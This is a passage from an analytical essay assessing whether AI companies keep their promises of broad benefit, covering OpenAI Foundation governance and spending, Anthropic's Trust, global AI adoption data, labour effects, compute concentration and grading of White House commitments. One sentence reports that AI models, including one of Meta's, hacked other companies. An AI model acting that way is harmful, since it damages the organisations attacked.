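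Those decisions look bad in hindsight, but they don't show that any director put profit before safety. The staff may have misjudged the danger, and the directors may never have heard about it. The rule is very hard to check from outside because it covers which reasons directors may consider, so proving a breach would require records of what the board knew and why it acted as it did.

The evidence about the power to halt releases is better. When the restructuring was announced, Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This is a good answer to Weissman,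 although Kolter didn't say in his testimony how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. The group also worried about the overlap between the two boards. At the time, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the group's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. For some of the other ties, the group relied on The OpenAI Files, a collection of material by the watchdog organizations the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. A business tie doesn't prove that a director will put OpenAI's revenue first. But a majority of the company's directors must be independent,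 and under the California agreement the company's own board decides who qualifies.

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, but California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. On that reading, one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board.

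The company's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote. The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain, so a few pages of encouraging examples might be enough. The group asked for details such as when the committee had used its powers and the size of the committee's staff and budget. These details would make it much easier to check whether the Foundation really controls the company.

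### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and others for turning a charity into a business. His claims included breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable assets for something other than their intended purpose. A ruling on that claim could have shown how far OpenAI's mission binds the company.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

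The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). These dates are all years before the 2025 restructuring, so the verdict is weak evidence about whether that restructuring was lawful. Musk promised to appeal. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that the evidence for it was strong. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk does run a rival AI company, but his motives don't affect whether OpenAI broke its promises.

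The case still matters to anyone checking the mission. It shows that a donor can lose by waiting to sue, even though a charity may drift from its purpose so gradually that it is hard to say when the harm began. It also produced Kolter's account of the delayed models, which was in no annual report or tax form and came out because a court required people to answer questions under oath. In the same trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may reflect how the two organizations divide their work more than who has the final word.

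### The $25 billion

OpenAI first announced the pledge with its restructuring. In a March 2026 note, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor calls it "our previously announced $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience". It is the easiest of OpenAI's claims about broad benefit to measure, since it names an amount and two purposes, but it has no deadline. It also isn't in the memorandum with California, which sets no minimum rate of spending and states that it contains all the terms the parties agreed to. The Foundation could therefore take fifty years to spend the money without breaking the memorandum or the pledge.

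Taylor also writes that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Only the spending on life sciences and AI resilience counts towards the $25 billion pledge, so the Foundation could meet this one-year target without making equal progress on the pledge. AI resilience is a broad category that covers children's use of AI, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models.

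The table lists the grants for which the Foundation has announced a total.

| Announced | For what | Amount | Part of the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 208 community organizations in the US | $40.5 million | Apparently not |
| 2026 | Second wave from the same fund, including health projects | $9.5 million | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Scientific datasets for health research | Over $125 million | Yes |
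| October 2026 | 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and journalism | $50 million | Apparently not |

The community grants come from the People-First AI Fund, which the Foundation describes in *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients of the latest grants can use any company's AI or none, so the fund isn't simply a way to find customers for ChatGPT. Mahajan and Trefethen explain in *Public Data for Health* (2026) that the health grants will pay for datasets that no single institution has enough reason to fund. One project will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a potential drug. The Foundation has also started other programmes, including one on Alzheimer's disease.

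By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, an item on the Chinese business news site TMTPost. TMTPost attributes these figures to the Foundation's latest tax filing, but that filing covers only 2025, so the figures probably came from the Foundation itself.

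If every approved dollar counted towards the pledge, the Foundation would have approved 4% of the $25 billion. "Several hundred million" could mean about $200 million to $900 million, or 0.8% to 3.6% of the pledge. These percentages are upper limits for the share paid, because some of the money went to community groups and perhaps to jobs programmes. The health datasets, which clearly count, make up 0.5% of the pledge.

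The Foundation is giving much faster than it used to. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, and it has approved its first billion dollars several months before the end of the year in Taylor's note. At a billion dollars every eight months, the $25 billion would still take nearly 17 years, and longer if part of each billion went to other causes.

Not For Private Gain finds this surprisingly slow for an organization whose leaders think AGI is close. Altman said in an August interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If so, most of the money for helping society prepare would arrive after AGI. The group also compares the Foundation with private foundations, which must pay out about 5% of their assets a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a different kind of charity. Its assets were worth $167 billion at the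 end of 2025, so 5% would be about $8.4 billion a year, enough to fulfill the $25 billion pledge in three years.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation can't spend shares. It had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, and nearly all of its wealth is still in OpenAI, whose shares it can't yet sell on a public market. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, and a new team that tried to give away $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it. These are good reasons for a slow start but weaker reasons for not setting a deadline, since the Foundation could choose one that allowed for a delayed share sale.

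Not For Private Gain questions who should be paying, as well as the pace. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing as companies. If charitable money pays for something OpenAI would otherwise have bought, the public gains nothing extra. Whether that has happened can't be determined from the Foundation's total grants, because it depends on what the company would have done without the Foundation.

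### What the tax filings can show

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 became public knowledge on 1 December 2026, when The New York Times reported on it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. The filing shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations, which agrees with the Foundation's public announcement of $40.5 million to 208 and is a small success for outside checking.

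The filing for 2024 also came out about eleven months after the year ended. If the Foundation keeps to this schedule, its 2026 grants will appear in late 2027. Form 990 lists a charity's larger grants to American organizations by recipient, amount and purpose, so readers will then be able to add up the grants for health and AI resilience. The form has no field for marking grants as part of the $25 billion pledge, so readers will have to decide which ones count. The Foundation could make this unnecessary by publishing a running total of what it has approved and paid towards the pledge.

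The $25 billion pledge is about 15% of the assets that the filing lists for the Foundation at the end of 2025. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the rest it will spend, or when. The assets consist of $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion worth, so their value rises and falls with the company's, and the Foundation can give away more if the company makes more money. This is awkward for directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide whether a model is safe, because the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders.

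Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press (via WTOP News) that people tend to focus on the money. He said it is equally important "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned", but cautioned that tax forms are not well suited to showing this. Completing the pledge would prove only that the Foundation had spent $25 billion. An Alzheimer's treatment it funded might reach everyone who needed it or only those who could pay.

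### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity and has no equivalent of the Foundation's stake. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the power to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Separately, Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

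| Promise | Term defined? | Measure? | Date? | Evidence outsiders can see? | Outside judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation will spend $25 billion | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, about a year late | None named |
| Anthropic's Trust will choose most directors | Yes | Yes | Tied to milestones | Yes, the list of directors | None named |
| Anthropic's founders will give away 80% of their wealth | Partly | Yes | None given in the essay | Some | None named |

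The Trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation in that its members don't profit when the company does. But it is weaker in that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, whereas OpenAI's investors can't take away the Foundation's control unless its board agrees. Outsiders can easily check who appointed each director, but it would be much harder for them to show that the Trust's directors had made decisions that other directors would not have made.

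The founders' pledge would be worth far more than $25 billion if Anthropic's shares held their value and the founders' stakes were large enough, but neither is guaranteed. The pledge is also harder to audit than a fixed sum because it is 80% of a fortune that changes every day. The essay leaves open whether money counts as given away once it is in a fund the founder still advises. Anthropic's directors and senior officers have had to disclose gifts of its stock since the shares began trading in November 2026, which will give the public some evidence of whether the founders in those roles are keeping their word.

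## Promises of access for everyone and widely shared gains

Grants and founders' pledges will reach only some people, but AI companies also promise that everyone will benefit from the technology itself. OpenAI's June plan includes a "personal AGI" for every person on Earth. Almost a year earlier, in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company's vision was "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities. Like Altman and Pachocki, Zuckerberg gave no date.

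Both companies also expect access to bring people income and power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserve to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. But according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity and jobs, partly because some have weak electricity supply, skills and institutions.

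User counts and pay statistics are the obvious measures of access and income, but they leave out the quality of the model people get and a service's value to them beyond its price. To assess how power is distributed, outsiders can ask who owns the computing capacity, who holds the models' weights, and who makes the decisions.

### One person in seven

OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT is 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, gave it in an early November 2026 interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*. That is about 14% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, if every user is a different person. Some people have separate home and work accounts, so the true share is probably a little lower. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where about a sixth of the world's people live.

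Fry said that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in the previous two months. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI passed 1 billion users in August and was citing 1.2 billion by late September. If those dates are right, most of the growth came before the period Fry described, and the published count had not changed for more than a month.

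"A billion users" has referred to three different measures in 2026. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). OpenAI also announced that its models had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. That total included people who used the models through other companies' products, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The August figure was the first to count weekly users of ChatGPT itself, the strictest of the three measures. OpenAI reached that mark about seven months later than it had forecast, a prediction about access that outsiders could check.

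Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymous usage data from its own software, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8% of the world's working-age population, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%.

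About 5.4 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's estimate comes to roughly 1 billion users. That is probably too low. By their sellers' counts, ChatGPT's app alone had a billion monthly users in May, and Google's Gemini had 950 million by July. Many people use both, and some are outside the age range, but those counts also miss most users in China, who mainly use other products. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* notes that Microsoft's measure leaves out some newer AI services, and that Microsoft expects its next report to raise China's figure in particular. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the data, adds that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

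Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) gives a much higher figure. It attributes to Stanford University's AI Index the claim that generative AI has reached 53% of the world's population, and it puts the United States at 28.3%. In Microsoft's data for late 2025, only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were above 53%, so 53% can't be the world average by Microsoft's measure.

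### Is the gap between rich and poor countries growing?

Microsoft reports that the gap between the Global North, its term for richer economies, and the Global South is widening. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and the latest from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The last column is calculated from the others.

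| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period, but the ratio has barely changed. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast in late 2025, because it rose by 1.8 points, compared with 1.0 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, the two grew at almost the same rate, 7.9% and 7.6%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the one in points is more relevant to a promise about everyone because it measures how many more people in every hundred have started using AI.

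At the latest rate of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about 26 years to reach 100%. Adoption rarely grows at a constant rate, so this figure only illustrates the size of the gap. Some of the obstacles also have little to do with AI companies, and making a chatbot free does not remove them. Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the electricity, connectivity or computing needed to use AI at all. It also found low adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

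Anthropic's data show a wider gap between countries. In the company's September 2025 Economic Index, Singapore's share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age people, and Nigeria's was about 0.2 times. Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use per person, so a country with twice the income per person would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. Claude is popular with programmers and businesses, which probably makes its use more unequal than the use of AI in general.

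*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), the most detailed study of ChatGPT's users, is more encouraging. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts, so that no person had to read them. They found that by May 2025, use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much smaller base. The share of users with typically feminine first names had risen from about a fifth soon after launch to just over half. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

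A year later, OpenAI updated part of this picture in vaguer terms. It wrote in its policy agenda that as many women as men use its tools, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, "mirroring the broader global workforce". Well over nine tenths of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. The statement about incomes would be true even if only 51% of ChatGPT's users did, but those users would then be much richer than the world's workers overall. Checking whether users' incomes mirror the workforce's would require the actual percentage, by country.

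Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell AI. Microsoft's are the most useful for comparing countries because they cover rivals' products too, but Microsoft sells AI and has invested heavily in OpenAI. A household survey that asked the same questions in many countries would be a better check, especially on people who have never used a chatbot and so don't appear in usage data.

### What people get for free

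A user count gives equal weight to someone with the best model and someone with the cheapest. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, the default on its free and low-priced Go plans, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT had just over 50 million paying subscribers in July, so about one user in twenty paid for any plan. Those subscribers were about 0.6% of the world's population.

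For everyday questions, the difference may be small. In OpenAI's own tests, reported by Asianet Newsable, Sol made about 68% fewer factual errors than an older model, and Luna made 62% fewer. Free users also got text chat without message limits and a button that makes Luna think for longer. The difference is probably much larger for long tasks, such as writing software or running a business, the uses Altman and Zuckerberg expect to make people prosperous.

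Companies can fairly argue that they give away a remarkable amount. Few people could afford a private tutor or a lawyer on call before 2022, and hundreds of millions now have a rough substitute for free. The price of a given level of ability has also fallen sharply. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 calculated that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents two years later, a more than 280-fold drop. People in poorer countries also seem to put AI to good use. Blu Radio, citing Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant, reports that users in economies like Colombia's ask for help with schoolwork about a third more often than the world average.

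In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the dollar value of such benefits by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million regular users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, while AI companies' revenue from those products was around $7 billion. By these figures, users kept more than nine tenths of the value. The average may depend on a few enthusiasts, and people are not used to pricing something they get for free. But the estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for the companies' revenue to exceed the benefit to users.

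However, a falling price for a fixed level of ability only guarantees people access to an older generation of AI. The promises are about the best systems, which are still expensive to run. OpenAI expected to take in $25 billion in 2026 and spend $25 billion more than that, according to PYMNTS. That shortfall is about $25 for each of its billion users. Much of the extra spending is on research, but investors are at least partly subsidizing the free service, and they will eventually want their money back.

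Advertising is one way to fund broad access to AI. OpenAI has tested ads in its free and Go plans in the United States, according to The Keyword, and Meta already depends on ads. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although ads brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg promises agents that pursue each user's goals rather than the company's. He expects mass adoption to show that Meta has succeeded, since people won't trust agents that work against them. But billions of people already use services they distrust, so adoption alone wouldn't show that the agents serve their users. If an agent recommends running shoes, its user would have to know who, if anyone, paid for the recommendation to tell whose goal it served.

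For people who want more than the free version, Zuckerberg proposes an auction of computing power, which is supposed to guarantee everyone "the lowest price possible" and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids depend on how much money people have as well as how much they need the computing power. A hedge fund might bid $500 to explore a mildly interesting idea, while a student who could pass an exam with an extra hour of computing might bid only $2. Similarly, in the lawyer example, if both sides have a superintelligent lawyer but one can buy a hundred times as much computing power, the richer side may keep its advantage in court.

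### Pay, jobs and who keeps the gains

So far, economists have found clearer effects on young people's jobs than on anyone's pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, after the researchers accounted for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022.

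The timing of the decline is consistent with AI as a cause, but technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made them cautious. The study tested for these explanations, for example by leaving out technology firms, and still found the decline. Exame, reporting on the 2026 edition of the AI Index, repeats the figure of almost 20% for young developers and adds that overall employment had not shown large losses.

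For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. Their pay and hours hardly changed, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Only 3% to 7% of the gain in productivity reached workers' earnings, so someone who became 3% more productive would earn perhaps 0.1% or 0.2% more. The rest may have gone to employers, customers or longer breaks for workers.

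Both studies are good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents that can do a day's work alone. They show that people can have access to AI and find it useful without earning more. Conversely, a country can profit from AI without leading in its use. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and so to much of the profit, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked it only 21st for use, at 31.3%.

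If wages don't spread the gains, governments or companies would have to spread them some other way. OpenAI's policy agenda refers to an economic plan that "contemplates" tax reform, stronger safety nets and public wealth funds. These funds would hold investments on citizens' behalf and could pay them a share of the returns. The agenda doesn't specify how large a fund should be or what OpenAI would contribute. People could hold OpenAI to the claim if it included specific amounts, such as a contribution of 5% of the company's shares and a set yearly payment to every adult.

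In the one example where Zuckerberg gives an amount, he says teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data centre, received a $50,000 bonus because the project had raised tax revenue. The parish's accounts should show whether this is right. The sum would be life-changing for those teachers, but most people don't live near a data centre, and the money comes from taxes on construction and property, which a car factory would also pay. Zuckerberg also predicts that AI will increase employment "over time", but he gives no date by which the prediction could be tested.

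### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that by 2035 real incomes have risen by a third and most people credit AI. OpenAI might then claim to have kept its promise. To know how much of the rise OpenAI caused, we would need to estimate what incomes would have been without OpenAI, which economists call the counterfactual. Official statistics don't include this estimate because they measure only actual incomes.

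Altman and Pachocki's own historical example has this problem. They credit twentieth-century gains in lifespan and income "in no small part" to advances that electrification enabled or accelerated. Vaccines, sewers and schools also spread during those decades, some with the help of electricity and some without, so the total gains don't show how much electricity contributed. Any one power company's contribution is even harder to determine, because if the company that wired a town had gone bankrupt, another would probably have replaced it within a few years.

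The same reasoning can reduce the credit due to an AI company. Suppose the average user values ChatGPT at $98 a month and would value the best rival at $90. If ChatGPT disappeared, that user could switch to the rival and lose only $8 of value a month. Across 82 million Americans, that is about $8 billion a year, a twelfth of the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated for generative AI as a whole. Gemini's 950 million users suggest that good substitutes exist.

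A company can also deserve credit for benefits from products it didn't make. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed rivals to release their own chatbots sooner, and competition keeps all of them cheap. If OpenAI brought the whole industry forward by a year, it deserves credit for that year of benefits, but also some of the blame for that year's harms and for any safety work the industry skipped in the rush.

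Economists usually estimate the effect of something by comparing people who got it with similar people who didn't. This is difficult with free chatbots because they arrive almost everywhere at once, and early users tend to be younger, richer and keener on technology. A company could create a fair comparison by running a lottery. For example, OpenAI could offer its best paid plan free for two years to 10,000 people drawn at random from a larger group of applicants in several poorer countries, and let outside economists track all the applicants' earnings. This would measure what the better model adds to the free one, which is close to what a "personal AGI" is supposed to provide. It would miss effects on people outside the trial, such as workers who lose customers to the lottery winners.

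### Who holds the machines and the models

OpenAI wants power to be "broadly distributed", and Zuckerberg calls a balance of power that favours individuals the key to a good future. Ownership of computing power has instead become more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 of the large clusters of chips that companies and governments use for AI. Companies' share of the total computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, mostly because the shares of governments and universities fell. About three quarters of the computing power was in the United States. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's clusters, but the missing ones would have to be very different to reverse these findings.

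Individuals can have some power over machines they don't own if the owners let them direct the work. Zuckerberg writes that a laboratory must give a "substantial" amount of its computing power to AI that improves itself to avoid falling behind. He also commits "the significant majority" to people's own goals. This is one of the most testable ideas in the essay, because Meta could report each year what share of its computing went to users, to its own research and to choosing which ads people see. Zuckerberg gives no figures for these shares.

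Releasing a model's weights distributes power more directly, because anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Meta has changed course on this twice. It became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, starting in February 2023. In the July 2025 letter that promised superintelligence for everyone, Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Over the following year, Meta released both open and closed models.

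In August 2026 Meta returned to open-weight releases. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan suggests that Meta changed course for commercial reasons, since its recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and openness would set it apart. Meta had promised to open a specific model, and it did so about two months later, announcing the release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

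Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. That fits in the combined memory of the two top-end Apple desktop computers Meta recommends, which have 512 gigabytes each, but few households own even one. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* points out that running such models at scale can take significant computing resources and expertise. Most people will therefore use the model through a company that hosts it, but they can choose among several, which limits what each can charge. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so Meta still decides which developers qualify.

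An open release distributes less power the later it comes. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, a developer that sells a model for a few months before opening its weights has already had much of the benefit of being first. The delay between a company's best internal model and its best open one would be a simple measure of how far it distributes power, and outsiders can calculate part of it from release dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would do worse than Meta on this measure, since they generally don't release the weights of their most advanced models.

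Some models don't reach the public in any form. Anthropic's Model 2 is one example, and OpenAI's Astra was another until its release in September. Zuckerberg calls laboratories that train powerful models and withhold them "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power, even if their reasons are responsible. Safety can be a good reason to hold a model back. Giving everyone the hacking abilities OpenAI suspected in Astra would fulfil a promise of universal access, but it would be dangerous.

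Zuckerberg argues that universal access makes everyone safer, because defenders will use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. This could be true of software that someone maintains, but it is less convincing for a rural hospital that hasn't updated its computers in years, because an attacker needs to find only one unfixed weakness. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI, said Meta had no good reason to think it could control systems far smarter than people (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

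Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models help people defend themselves. But Lane objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even if the models were fully open. People who run an open model still depend on its developer's training choices and on the developer for the next model.

Very few people at each leading company decide what to build and release. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that no one, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence. He also acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", which means he has enough votes to choose the directors. A published record of each review, including any release the directors delayed or refused,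 would help outsiders judge how independent the directors are.

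## Scoring companies on their commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), to guard the models' weights, and to support the use of AI against "society's greatest challenges". The White House described the commitments in three pages, without saying how much a company had to do to meet them. In August 2025, a team of researchers published grades for all 16 companies on all eight commitments, using only public evidence.

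### From a promise to a yes or no

The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no tests and wrote criteria for each. A company got a point if public documents showed that it met the criteria. For tests about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship model or system at the end of 2024.

With 16 companies, this came to 480 yes-or-no decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, giving a source and a quotation to justify it. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 before settling on a score. The team called the 75.6% rate substantial agreement, but some of it could be luck. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time (the share of points the companies finally received) would have agreed on about half the decisions. The actual rate was roughly midway between that and full agreement. The researchers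 blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. They published their reasons for all 480 scores, so anyone can dispute a particular one.

In the commitment on model weights, for example, companies promised to keep weights in a secure environment, to run "a robust insider threat detection program", and to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". Each promise became one test. To pass the access test, a company had to restrict access to the weights themselves; restrictions on data or code did not count.

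OpenAI passed because it described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, failed because it only described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Anthropic failed too, because its policy covered access management without specifically mentioning weights. Google passed, although the researchers didn't mention weights in their stated reason either.

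The average score for the commitment to protect model weights was 23%, the lowest of the eight commitments. The study's opening summary gives 17%, and the difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average is 17%.

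### The best, the average and the worst

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with four points (13%).

| Commitment | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
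| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% is misleading, as the researchers acknowledge. Half of the companies received all four points because their flagship models did not produce audio or images, which left nothing to trace. Apple, whose models did, scored zero. Its total would have doubled from four points to eight if its models had produced neither. Without the points companies received by default, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 46%, and Palantir would lose half of its 14 points.

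The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. However, the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the tests on sharing information. Those two tests are worth about 7 percentage points, so they could explain about a fifth of the gap.

### Grading society's greatest challenges

The commitment closest to broad benefit was to support developing advanced AI that can help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. Companies also promised to support training that would help students and workers prosper from AI, and to help citizens understand it. Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all scored zero on this commitment, although Anthropic came second overall.

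The White House gave examples of great challenges but no test for whether a company had done enough about them. The researchers therefore counted a project only if it involved more than funding, served the public rather than profit, and addressed a fundamental and widely recognized problem. These criteria are sensible, but applying them took a lot of judgement.

OpenAI passed for working with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Amazon failed, even though businesses use its services to develop drugs and save energy, because the researchers considered those services commercial. Yet Palantir passed for a partnership with an energy company that uses Palantir's software to help with the move to green energy, which could easily be commercial too.

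Cohere failed despite Aya, its project to make AI work in more languages. The researchers called the project "highly commendable" but thought it addressed a less fundamental problem than those such as cancer treatment. People whose languages have little digital text might consider the language problem just as fundamental.

No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers did not count it because its description mentioned AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact. This is a strict reading of the commitment. The researchers were more lenient about developing AI for great challenges, where a single suitable partnership was enough.

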